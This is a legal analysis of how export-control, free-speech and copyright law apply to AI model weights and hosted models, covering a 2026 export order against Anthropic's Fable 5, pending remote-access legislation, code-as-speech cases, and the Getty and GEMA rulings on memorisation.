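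Distillation produces a second model that may behave much like the original, but it has different weights and does not reveal the original's. Distillation also takes many questions, so a control aimed at it could limit how many each customer may ask, or require providers to look for suspicious patterns. The June order applied even to a customer's first question. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that Congress has been considering more targeted measures, including a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on countering foreign distillation campaigns.

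Sanctions law would have avoided some of these problems. The Treasury Department administers sanctions under a statute that covers transactions as well as exports, so it has less need to identify an item that was transferred. Its Russia sanctions already extend to certain cloud-based services. Harvard Law Review nevertheless considers sanctions a weaker basis for the June order, partly because the statute exempts informational materials. Commerce also can't necessarily use Treasury's broader powers, because the two departments act under different statutes.

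### How officials defended the order

The officials who defended the order stressed danger and urgency. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Sacks accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

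Asked at the July hearing about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, had carried out the evaluation. Kessler also expected the decision to influence other companies. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release, and Kessler warned that developers who ignored it now knew that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

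Hoefer helps explain why the two sides disagreed about what the same demonstration proved. Anthropic was asking whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives took a similar view in an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government may instead have been asking whether the model had a dangerous capability at all. That approach leads to controls on many more models, but Hoefer takes it seriously because a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act after the capability has spread.

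A defence of this kind could justify a law that lets the government suspend a dangerous model. Anthropic itself supports such a power, if a transparent and fair statutory process governs it. But neither Sacks nor Kessler explained why answering a foreigner's question is an export. The danger an item poses does not expand an official's power to license exports.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its software developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, as reported in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside,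 and announced that it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

Legion's main statutory claim was that the department had exceeded its powers, because neither the Export Control Reform Act nor the EAR's definition of an export treats access to a hosted model as a release. This was a sensible choice because Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. A complaint that the department had acted hastily or explained itself poorly would therefore have faced a serious obstacle. Legion also argued that Fable is informational material, but that argument belongs with the free-speech questions.

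Legion was a good plaintiff for testing the order's breadth because it is an American company, its foreign developers live in an allied country, and nobody had connected them with military intelligence. But because the developers were outside the United States, Legion's case would not necessarily have decided whether a foreign engineer in California receives a deemed export.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears to have been published. Legion could argue that the case still matters because Lutnick expressly reserved the option to reimpose the requirement, but courts are often reluctant to rule on an order that no longer exists.

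### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question by adding remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department may control. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the *Remote Access Security Act*, on 12 January 2026. Four senators had introduced a narrower bill, also called the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), on 17 December, and the Senate sent it to the banking committee. On 30 June, the law firm Mayer Brown still described the legislation as pending.

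| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people connected with certain countries, including China |
| Means of access | Any network connection, including the internet | Cloud infrastructure services |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and away from the item |
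| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No expiry date | Ten years |

The House version could probably have supported the June order. Fable's weights would be the item, and the Toronto programmer would be a foreign person accessing it over the internet. The programmer in San Francisco would qualify too if the server was somewhere else. The Secretary of Commerce would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, but Lutnick had in effect already done so. One could still argue that a user who receives answers has access to a service and not to the weights, though the bill's broad wording makes that argument difficult.

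The Senate version would not have supported it. Cloud infrastructure means rented processors, storage and networks on which customers run software they choose, while a customer who asks Claude questions is using the provider's finished software. The Canadian developers would not count as foreign persons of concern either. The senators worried mainly about customers who rent chips, and their examples of serious risk begin with someone training a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks, or evades human control.

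Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown see the legislation as a sign that the department lacked power over remote access in June. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 is limited evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The Bureau's own advisory opinions are better evidence because they record how the agency understood the rules before it had a reason to want a different answer.

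### Controlling the chips instead

The Bureau's rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, restricted some remote access without calling it an export, by attaching the restriction to the chips. Companies based in China already needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips, but they could rent the same chips in another country's data centres. The Bureau's 2009 opinion had put such rentals outside the EAR.

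Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose parent is headquartered in one of those places. The Bureau calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". It will decide applications case by case, and it exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

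Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, and about 760 of them reach the threshold. Leading laboratories would consider that a small cluster. At 40% of peak speed, it would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that defined a controlled model in the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, which may explain the low threshold.

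Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary. Their combined score is about 15.8 million. If the exporter knew of the arrangement when it shipped the chips, it needed a licence. If the data centre signs up the subsidiary only after the chips arrive, the data centre is responsible instead, because the rule also covers a change in how it uses chips it already has. Splitting the work between two sites does not avoid the requirement if they are networked to operate as one. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence.

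A rule on chips gives officials something to count and a supplier who can refuse customers. But the rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are, and a Chinese company can conceal its identity by using a shell company in another country. The rule also does little to limit access to finished models. A Chinese company that sends questions to an American model on a server in California is not renting chips abroad. If the model runs in a foreign data centre, an extremely heavy user could arguably receive enough computing power indirectly to trigger the rule, but an ordinary customer would receive far too little.

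The same rule formally removed ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster, so American export law no longer has an entry for model weights. Wiley believes the Bureau has narrowed but not abandoned its old position on cloud services. If the department again wants to stop foreigners from using a hosted model, it will face the question about release that it left unanswered in June.

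## Whether weights are protected speech

Even where a statute gives an agency power over model weights, the First Amendment may limit how the agency uses that power. If publishing weights is speech, the government must justify in court any rule that restricts it, but if it is more like shipping a machine, almost any sensible reason is enough. American judges have decided cases about computer code since the 1990s, but no appeals court appears to have ruled on weights.

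Lawyers distinguish coverage from protection. The First Amendment covers an activity if it applies to that activity at all, and it protects a covered activity if the government fails to justify its rule. A court can therefore find that an activity is covered and still uphold the rule.

### The source-code cases

Lawyers often cite three older cases to support the slogan "code is speech". In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause reviewed all three and found them more complicated than the slogan.

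Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department, which then licensed exports of encryption, refused to let him publish either the source code or a paper describing the method. Bernstein sued. By the time the case reached the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing, so the dispute was about the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

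Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for a divided panel in 1999, held that source code is expression when cryptographers use it as they ordinarily do, to set out ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. The panel did not rule on object code. It also held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes Fletcher's complaint that officials could "restrain speech indefinitely with no clear criteria for review". Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code a building tool.

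The opinion never became binding precedent. Chief Judge Hug withdrew it in September 1999, after the court's judges voted to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government then let Bernstein publish, and the rehearing never took place. Other courts have cited the opinion's reasoning since.

A second professor, Peter Junger, wanted to post encryption code online to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, and that the code's function should be considered when deciding whether the government could justify restricting it. It sent that question back to the lower court.

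The defendant in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) had posted the source and object code of a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that either form could convey information to another programmer, but it upheld the ban on distributing the program because the ban applied to the code's capacity to make a computer decrypt a disc. The court also thought the recipient mattered. In its view, a programmer who uses code only to instruct a computer is not speaking in the constitutional sense, while one who supplies a program to an ordinary user may or may not be.

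### What the government has to prove

In both *Junger* and *Corley*, the judges chose intermediate scrutiny, the test for content-neutral rules. A rule is content-neutral if it applies regardless of the message and the government did not adopt it because it disapproves of what someone is saying. Under this test, the government must show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

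Most rules that single out speech for its subject or viewpoint face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. A ban on publishing models that criticise the president would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail. A limit on publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would probably face only intermediate scrutiny, because the number of operations does not indicate what views a model's output expresses.

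When a licensing scheme has officials judge the content of speech before allowing it, the Supreme Court requires a short deadline for the decision and prompt review by a court, and it places the burden of proof on the government. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court relaxed these requirements for content-neutral permits, but it still expected adequate standards for officials to apply and effective judicial review.

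### Code for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that may be used to program a printer to make a firearm. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is speech.

Judge Krause, writing for the Third Circuit in February 2026, rejected that argument. The First Amendment can protect code, but anyone who invokes it must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. It does not protect "purely functional code." Krause borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to teach it that way. A musical score is different because nobody has a purely functional use for one.

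The company also argued that its files were information, and that all information is speech. Krause instead compared the files to aeronautical charts, which an earlier court had treated as technical tools, like a compass, even though they contain plenty of information. The court adopted a five-factor test: the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates.

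Defense Distributed lost because its complaint mostly asserted that the files had scientific, artistic and political value, without explaining how anyone used them to communicate. Defense Distributed had turned down a chance to add details. The court therefore never decided whether files for printing guns are speech, or whether New Jersey's law is valid. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the decision as an opening for technology companies if judges find their code sufficiently expressive.

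In its *Petition and Appendix Volume 1 of 2* (2026), Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to restore the approach in *Junger*. It pointed out that threats and incitement also have practical effects, yet courts treat them as speech first and then ask whether the government may punish them. It also objected that a plaintiff with an unfamiliar technology would need to plead expert-level detail before a court considered the government's justification. That objection has some force for weights, which few judges have considered.

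The two appeals courts' rules conflict, which the company describes as a clean split, but Junger, who wrote code to teach with it, would probably have satisfied Krause's test as well. A federal court in Florida adopted the five factors within about two weeks of the decision. According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), New Jersey initially chose not to respond to the petition, but filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court requested a response. The docket shows no decision yet on whether the Court will hear the case.

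### Applying the five factors to weights

| Factor | A paper about a model | The model's weights | Answers from a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Prose, equations, some source code | Numbers that people can't read directly | Usually ordinary language |
| Use | People read it | Computers run them, and some researchers study them | People read them, or software acts on them |
| Who communicates with whom | Researcher to reader | Developer to anyone who downloads the file | Disputed speaker, to the user |
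| Purpose | To explain | Mainly to run the model | To inform, or to carry out a task |
| What it communicates | Methods and findings | Little that anyone can see without tools | Whatever the answer says |

A research paper describing a training method is an easy case for coverage as speech. A government that stopped researchers from publishing the description would be restricting ideas in their most familiar form, even if a rival laboratory could use it to build a dangerous model. Source code in the paper would also have a good claim to coverage.

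It is hard to identify the speaker behind a set of weights, since an optimisation algorithm sets the numbers. But a bookshop can claim First Amendment rights in books it didn't write, so a developer that publishes weights may not need to be their author to claim such rights. The developer also chooses the training data and decides how the model should behave. Defense Distributed quotes Justice Barrett's remark, in a 2024 case about social media, that an algorithm may "simply implement human beings' inherently expressive choice". Barrett was less sure that this holds when an AI tool makes the judgements itself. The remark therefore helps a developer that trained a model to express particular views more than it helps one that trained a general-purpose assistant.

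A bigger obstacle to treating weights as speech is that humans don't read them. The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote directly could be an exception, because other models translated it into readable Python. A research group might publish a file like that to explain how a network can play the game. The weights of a large commercial model are closer to the aeronautical chart, because people use them to get something done, and closer still to object code, because a machine reads them.

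A hosted model's answers are easier to defend as speech because people read them. Their status is still unsettled, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* a federal judge declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's words are speech. Users may also have their own right to receive the answers. But if a model breaks into a company's network, the government can treat that as conduct.

### Is there a general right to publish weights?

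The US government asked for comments on open-weight models in early 2024. A response led by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Mozilla warned against restricting them, saying that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, quotes this warning and argues that the source-code cases the response relied on do not support it.

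Rozenshtein compares a short Python program with the weights of a toy network. A beginner could follow the program, but an expert could not say what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with sophisticated software. People do learn from weights that way, but Kerr had used the example of a padlock to show the problem with treating an object as speech because people can learn from it. The best way to explain a new lock may be to hand one over and let the other person take it apart. If that made the lock speech, every product would be speech about itself, and the government could hardly regulate anything.

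One could argue that weights are protected even though nobody reads them, because nobody reads raw seismograph data either, and the First Amendment may well protect scientific data. Rozenshtein answers that weights are mainly for running a model, even if they also record information about its training data. This answer is persuasive when a company publishes a model for customers to install, but less so when a researcher publishes weights as evidence.

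Suppose a group reports that a few hundred units in a model cause it to refuse dangerous requests. Other researchers need those exact weights to check the claim, because training a new model from the paper's description would produce different weights. The Bernstein panel relied on similar facts, noting that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and let their peers test them. A defender of the comment can therefore say that the weights are part of these researchers' scientific argument, and that readers could not judge that argument if a rule allowed only the prose to be published.

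Weights might also be protected through the rights of the people who receive them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only if the addressee asked for it. A right to receive information does not depend on who composed it, so this argument avoids much of the difficulty of identifying who is speaking through a model's weights. Members of the Second Amendment Foundation, the gun-rights group that sued alongside Defense Distributed, make a similar claim about printable guns. But a recipient still has to show that the file communicates something, and the right to receive information does not extend to every useful product.

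Rozenshtein accepts that users of AI models may have First Amendment rights. The government could not ban a video game just because its object code is unreadable. But Rozenshtein reasons that most users don't need the weights, since they reach models through hosted services or run closed ones. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because in June 2026 the government cut off hosted access to two models, and people who already had a model's weights could have kept using it. Rozenshtein also allows that someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but an important government interest unrelated to the protest could still justify the restriction.

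Rozenshtein has the better argument about a general right, but some researchers have a stronger claim than Rozenshtein's test would give them. Rozenshtein would protect code only where its expressive role outweighs its functional one. Krause excluded purely functional code and otherwise looked at the particular use a law restricts. A university group that posts a small model with its paper could plausibly meet Krause's test, even though most people who download the file will only run it. A company that publishes the same kind of file to win customers would have more trouble meeting that test.

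### The Berman Amendment

Congress has protected some exchanges of information by statute. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most American sanctions, lets the president block dealings with foreign countries and people during a declared emergency. The Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress broadened in 1994, exempts the import and export of "information or informational materials" from that power. The exemption applies regardless of format, and the examples it lists include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. The exemption does not cover some items that were already under export controls for reasons such as national security.

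It is unclear whether the sanctions exemption for informational materials covers weights. Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as applying to materials that already exist. A finished weights file meets that condition, whereas a hosted model generates its answer only after the user asks. However, the answer is much more obviously information than the weights file is.

The government has itself relied on the exemption when doing so helped its case. In a Maine lawsuit over sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the plaintiffs objected in their *Amended Complaint* (2025) that a ban on providing "services" to the prosecutor covered protected speech. The government argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the ban was not based on content and would survive even strict scrutiny. It later contended in the *Government's Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025)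 that the ban, read together with the exemption, probably did not restrict the plaintiffs' activities at all. If the Treasury tried to apply sanctions to a hosted model by calling it a service, the company could cite that reading against it.

The Berman Amendment directly limits only the powers that IEEPA grants, and Harvard Law Review treats it as a limit that the EAR lack. But the EAR now rest on the Export Control Reform Act, and section 1754(b) of that Act bars the government from using it to control exports of items that IEEPA's exemptions put beyond the president's reach. A developer could therefore invoke the exemption against an export control too, though the government could reply that the exemption doesn't cover some items controlled for national security. When Bernstein's case reached the Ninth Circuit, the amendment applied directly, because an older export statute had lapsed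 and presidents were using IEEPA to keep the EAR in force. The EAR's own exclusion for published items serves a similar purpose, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote it and can narrow it, while only Congress can narrow the statutory exemption.

Legion LegalTech raised the exemption when it challenged the June 2026 order against Anthropic, arguing that Fable 5 is informational material. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its authority under both IEEPA and the Export Control Reform Act. Because Lutnick's letter relied on export-control law rather than emergency powers, the exemption could limit the order only through section 1754(b). No court ruled on the argument. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls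 in Law360*, an account from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

### Licensing, testing and disclosure

A rule requiring a licence to publish weights is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a duty to test or disclose. Suppose the Bureau ended the exclusion for published models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a university then applied for a licence to post such a model alongside a paper. The Bureau could show an important interest in keeping cyberattack tools from hostile governments, and could argue that punishment after publication would come too late because nobody can recall the copies.

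The licensing procedure would be harder to defend. Unless new safeguards were added, officials could refuse the university a licence without clear criteria, much as they could in Bernstein's case, and Congress has exempted most of their decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies. A court could strike down the scheme for those reasons without deciding how dangerous the model is. The government's best defence would be that the First Amendment doesn't cover weights. A licence requirement for a private sale to one foreign company would be easier to defend, because the seller is supplying a product and contributing little to scientific debate.

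The June order restricted answers as well as weights. Foreigners outside the United States generally can't invoke the First Amendment, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020, so Legion's Canadian developers would have had no claim of their own. As American companies, Anthropic and Legion could have brought a claim, and the order's breadth would have counted against the government under either level of scrutiny.

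A testing duty is less open to a free-speech challenge if the developer only has to run the tests and report the results before release. Tests of whether a model can break into a network measure what the model does, much as a crash test measures how a car performs. The legal risk grows if the developer must wait for official approval, because the duty then becomes a licensing requirement. It grows further if officials test for offensive or politically biased answers, because approval would then depend on the content of speech.

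A disclosure duty applies to the developer's own words, so the First Amendment covers it whether or not weights are speech. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make a business state uncontroversial facts about what it sells, but stricter about rules that make it state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. By that reasoning, a duty to report a theft of weights or the amount of computing power used in training should survive, but a duty to publish the company's opinion on whether its model could cause a catastrophe is less likely to.

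A law could also require developers to give the weights themselves to government testers. If weights are speech, a developer could object that this is compelled speech, although the government would reply that inspectors want to run the model rather than read it. A developer that had called its weights pure machinery, perhaps to avoid some other rule, would have difficulty making that objection.

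## Whether weights count as a copy of the works they were trained on

A developer copies millions of works to train a large model. It can delete those copies afterwards, but it keeps the weights, which it sells, licenses or publishes. Some copyright holders therefore argue that the weights are a copy of their works. English and German courts reached opposite results on this a week apart in November 2025, though the claims and evidence in the two cases differed.

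### Models trained abroad

Copyright is territorial. If a developer copies a photograph onto a server in Oregon, English copyright law does not apply to that act, so a photographer who wants to sue in London needs a wrong that took place in the United Kingdom. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, importing an "infringing copy" for business purposes, or selling or distributing one, is a separate wrong from making it, provided the defendant knew or had reason to believe that the copy was infringing. These rules suit goods such as pirated records pressed in one country and shipped to another.

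The Act defines an infringing copy as an "article" whose making infringed copyright. For an imported article, it is enough that making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed. A claim against a model trained abroad can therefore succeed if its weights are an article and if they are also an infringing copy. (Whether the developer has a copyright of its own in the weights is a separate matter.)

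### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty withdrew its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). Its main remaining copyright claim was that the weights were an infringing copy, which Stability had imported and distributed.

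In her High Court judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article need not be a physical object. Wiggin (2025) quotes her conclusion that an infringing copy may be "an electronic copy stored in intangible form". Otherwise, she reasoned, authors would lose protection whenever a copy was electronic and people dealt in it electronically. A dealer in pirated films, for example, would be liable for importing a disc but not for downloading the same film.

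Getty lost on the other condition. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) quotes Smith's finding that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns and features learned in training. Adde (2026) reports that the evidence in *Getty Images v Stability AI* was that the weights had never contained Getty's photographs. This matters because an English court held in 2004, in a case about games consoles, that a memory chip was an infringing copy for as long as it held copied game data. During Stable Diffusion's training, the photographs passed through the training computers' memory while an algorithm adjusted the weights, which were a separate set of numbers throughout.

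According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that whether an article is an infringing copy depends on how it was made. Training Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom would have required copying Getty's photographs, so making the weights there would have infringed copyright. On Getty's reading, that was enough to make the weights an infringing copy, even though Getty did not argue that they stored its photographs.

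The wording gives Getty some support, since the definition refers to an article's making and not its contents. Getty's reading also serves the purpose of the import rule, which is to stop people from avoiding British copyright by copying elsewhere. But if an engineer abroad photocopied an entire textbook without permission and used the photocopy to build a radio, the radio could count as an infringing copy, though nobody would call it a copy. Getty could reply that the photocopying is not part of making the radio, whereas copying is an unavoidable step in training. Courts would then have to decide which steps count as part of making each new product. Smith's reading is easier to apply and closer to the ordinary meaning of "copy".

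Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that Smith herself allowed Getty to appeal. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) gives the date of her decision as 16 December 2025. She thought the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), and does not appear to have given judgment yet. Its decision will not settle whether training a model in the United Kingdom infringes copyright, because Getty withdrew that claim.

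### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI*, GEMA's evidence was that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had been trained on the lyrics and that users could get ChatGPT to output them with fairly simple prompts.

On 11 November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by memorising song lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. It ordered OpenAI to stop infringing, disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and pay damages.

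OpenAI had relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court found the exception did not cover memorisation. Open Future reads the ruling as confirming that the exception covers AI training provided the model does not memorise the works, and criticises commentators who took it to mean that the exception never covers training.

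### GEMA v. Suno

The same court applied this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026 (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose service generates songs on request, over the music of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", and over the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style such as late-seventies disco, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno's models returned recognisable versions of the original tunes.

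Suno accepted that it had trained on the songs but denied that the weights contained them. It argued that the lyrics had narrowed the model's choices so much that a similar tune was likely. The court disagreed because lyrics affect which notes are stressed but leave the pitches, chords and tempo open, so a composer could set the same words as a slow ballad or a dance track. The court also cited an experiment by Roh and colleagues (2025), who gave Suno's model nonsense words that imitated the sound and rhyme of real lyrics. The model was especially good at producing music close to the original song.

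Suno also complained that GEMA had provoked the results with thousands of prompts. GEMA had entered 3,779, but only 338 concerned these songs, ranging from 4 for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". The court considered repetition harmless because entering an identical prompt in a new run leaves the weights and the probabilities unchanged. That is true, but each run gives the model another chance to reproduce the song. If a prompt had a 1% chance of producing a recognisable "Atemlos", the chance of getting at least one in 176 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁶, or about 83%. A single output for each song therefore shows little about how often ordinary users would get the tune. It is still good evidence of memorisation, since a model that had not retained the melody would have practically no chance of composing it.

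Suno's third argument was that its weights were too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The court found this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the model had memorised six works. It also refused to appoint an expert because, according to Conventus Law, Suno had neither engaged with the studies in evidence nor offered another explanation for the outputs.

In German law, a reproduction is a physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The court found that the weights were a fixation because they were stored on servers, and that they made the songs indirectly perceptible because a user could hear them by entering a prompt. It did not matter that no single weight contained a note. An MP3 file discards part of a recording, and some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file, yet both are copies.

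Suno replied that a copy must be precisely identifiable within the file. It relied on decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union, including one that refused copyright to the taste of a cheese because taste is too subjective to identify precisely. The Munich court pointed out that those decisions concern what qualifies as a protected work, and nobody doubts that songs qualify.

The court barred Suno from storing the songs as weights in Germany, offering the German public a service based on such weights, or distributing the infringing outputs there. Each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000. Suno must also disclose its income from four of the six works since July 2023 and pay damages for them. The court also barred Suno from copying the songs in the United States for training. Both sides had argued that claim under American law, and the court evidently rejected Suno's fair-use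 defence.

Suno served German users from servers in Germany, so a copy existed there regardless of where the training had taken place. GEMA could therefore sue over the weights without relying on an import rule. It can enforce the main orders before any appeal ends if it provides security of €150,000 for each. No higher court appears to have ruled in either GEMA case.

### What a model's answers prove about its weights

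Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the evidence against OpenAI concerned what ChatGPT could be induced to write, and that the court relied on assumptions about what this revealed about the weights. The objection is serious when a chatbot can search the web, because it might quote a song that its weights do not contain. It is much weaker when the model runs without access to outside text, because if someone enters a song's title and receives several verses word for word, the verses must have come from the weights.

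In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that a work isn't physically present in a model merely because someone could reconstruct it. There must be some such limit, or a piano would contain every sonata. But a pianist has to supply the notes, so a useful test is how much of the work the user supplies and how much the model adds. GEMA's prompts contained no melody, so the model supplied all of it. The test is harder to apply if a researcher enters half a page of a novel and the model continues with the next sentence, because some sentences are easy to guess.

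In the Munich court's view, weights can be a reproduction of a work even if only someone with full access to them can extract it. A filter that stops users from entering famous lyrics would therefore prevent some infringing outputs without changing whether the weights count as a reproduction. The filter would matter even less for an open-weight model, since anyone running the model could leave it out.

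### Copies of some works and not others

Memorisation varies greatly between works in the same training data. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models passages from books and measured how likely they were to continue with the exact next 50 tokens. An even chance of doing so requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each correct token, since 0.986⁵⁰ is roughly one half. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, but for 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey.

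Llama probably memorised more of Harry Potter than of *Sandman Slim* because far more quotations from it appear online. The Munich court noted that researchers attribute memorisation mainly to repetition in the training data. J. K. Rowling could therefore have a strong argument that the Llama file is a copy of a large part of her novel, while Kadrey would have a weak argument about his. A court could sensibly decide whether the file is a copy only in relation to a specific work.

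A model can memorize some of its training images even when its weights are too small to store them all. An early version of Stable Diffusion had a weights file of about four gigabytes and trained on roughly two billion images, which leaves two bytes per image, far too little to store a photograph. Yet when Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for the 350,000 images repeated most often in the training data, they recovered near-copies of about 100. This result is compatible with Smith's finding that the weights did not store Getty's photographs, because she was ruling on Getty's works and Getty had not alleged that the model stored them.

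Courts still have to decide how much of a work the weights must retain to count as a copy, and how reliably the model must reproduce it. The Court of Justice held in 2009 that even an 11-word extract can be a reproduction if it expresses the author's own creativity, so a developer can't assume that a memorised passage is too short to count. The Munich court added that a reproduction need not be repeatable. Neither point settles whether weights contain a paragraph that a model produces once in ten thousand attempts.

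### How far the English and German decisions conflict

| | Getty v. Stability AI | GEMA v. OpenAI | GEMA v. Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs | Lyrics of nine songs | Music of five songs and one refrain |
| Type of model | Images | Language | Music |
| Claim about the weights | Importing and distributing an infringing copy | Reproduction | Reproduction |
| Evidence that the weights held the works | None alleged | Lyrics returned after simple prompts | Tunes returned after prompts with lyrics, title and style |
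| Result | Not a copy | A copy of the lyrics | A copy of the music |

In *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, Osler predicts that an international consensus will take years. But much of the divergence comes from the different facts of the two cases. If GEMA had shown an English judge that a model's weights stored its songs, it would have met Smith's requirement for a stored copy. Getty would have had no basis for calling the weights a reproduction if it had sued in Munich without alleging memorisation. The type of model does not explain the different results, since image models can memorise pictures and language models do not memorise most of their training text.

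Courts may still disagree about what storage means. The Munich court found that the weights made the songs reproducible. Smith described weights as the product of learned patterns, and a later English judge could take that to mean that patterns are never a copy, however faithfully they reproduce a work. But that interpretation would be hard to reconcile with her broad reading of "article", which she adopted so that authors would not lose protection because of a copy's form.

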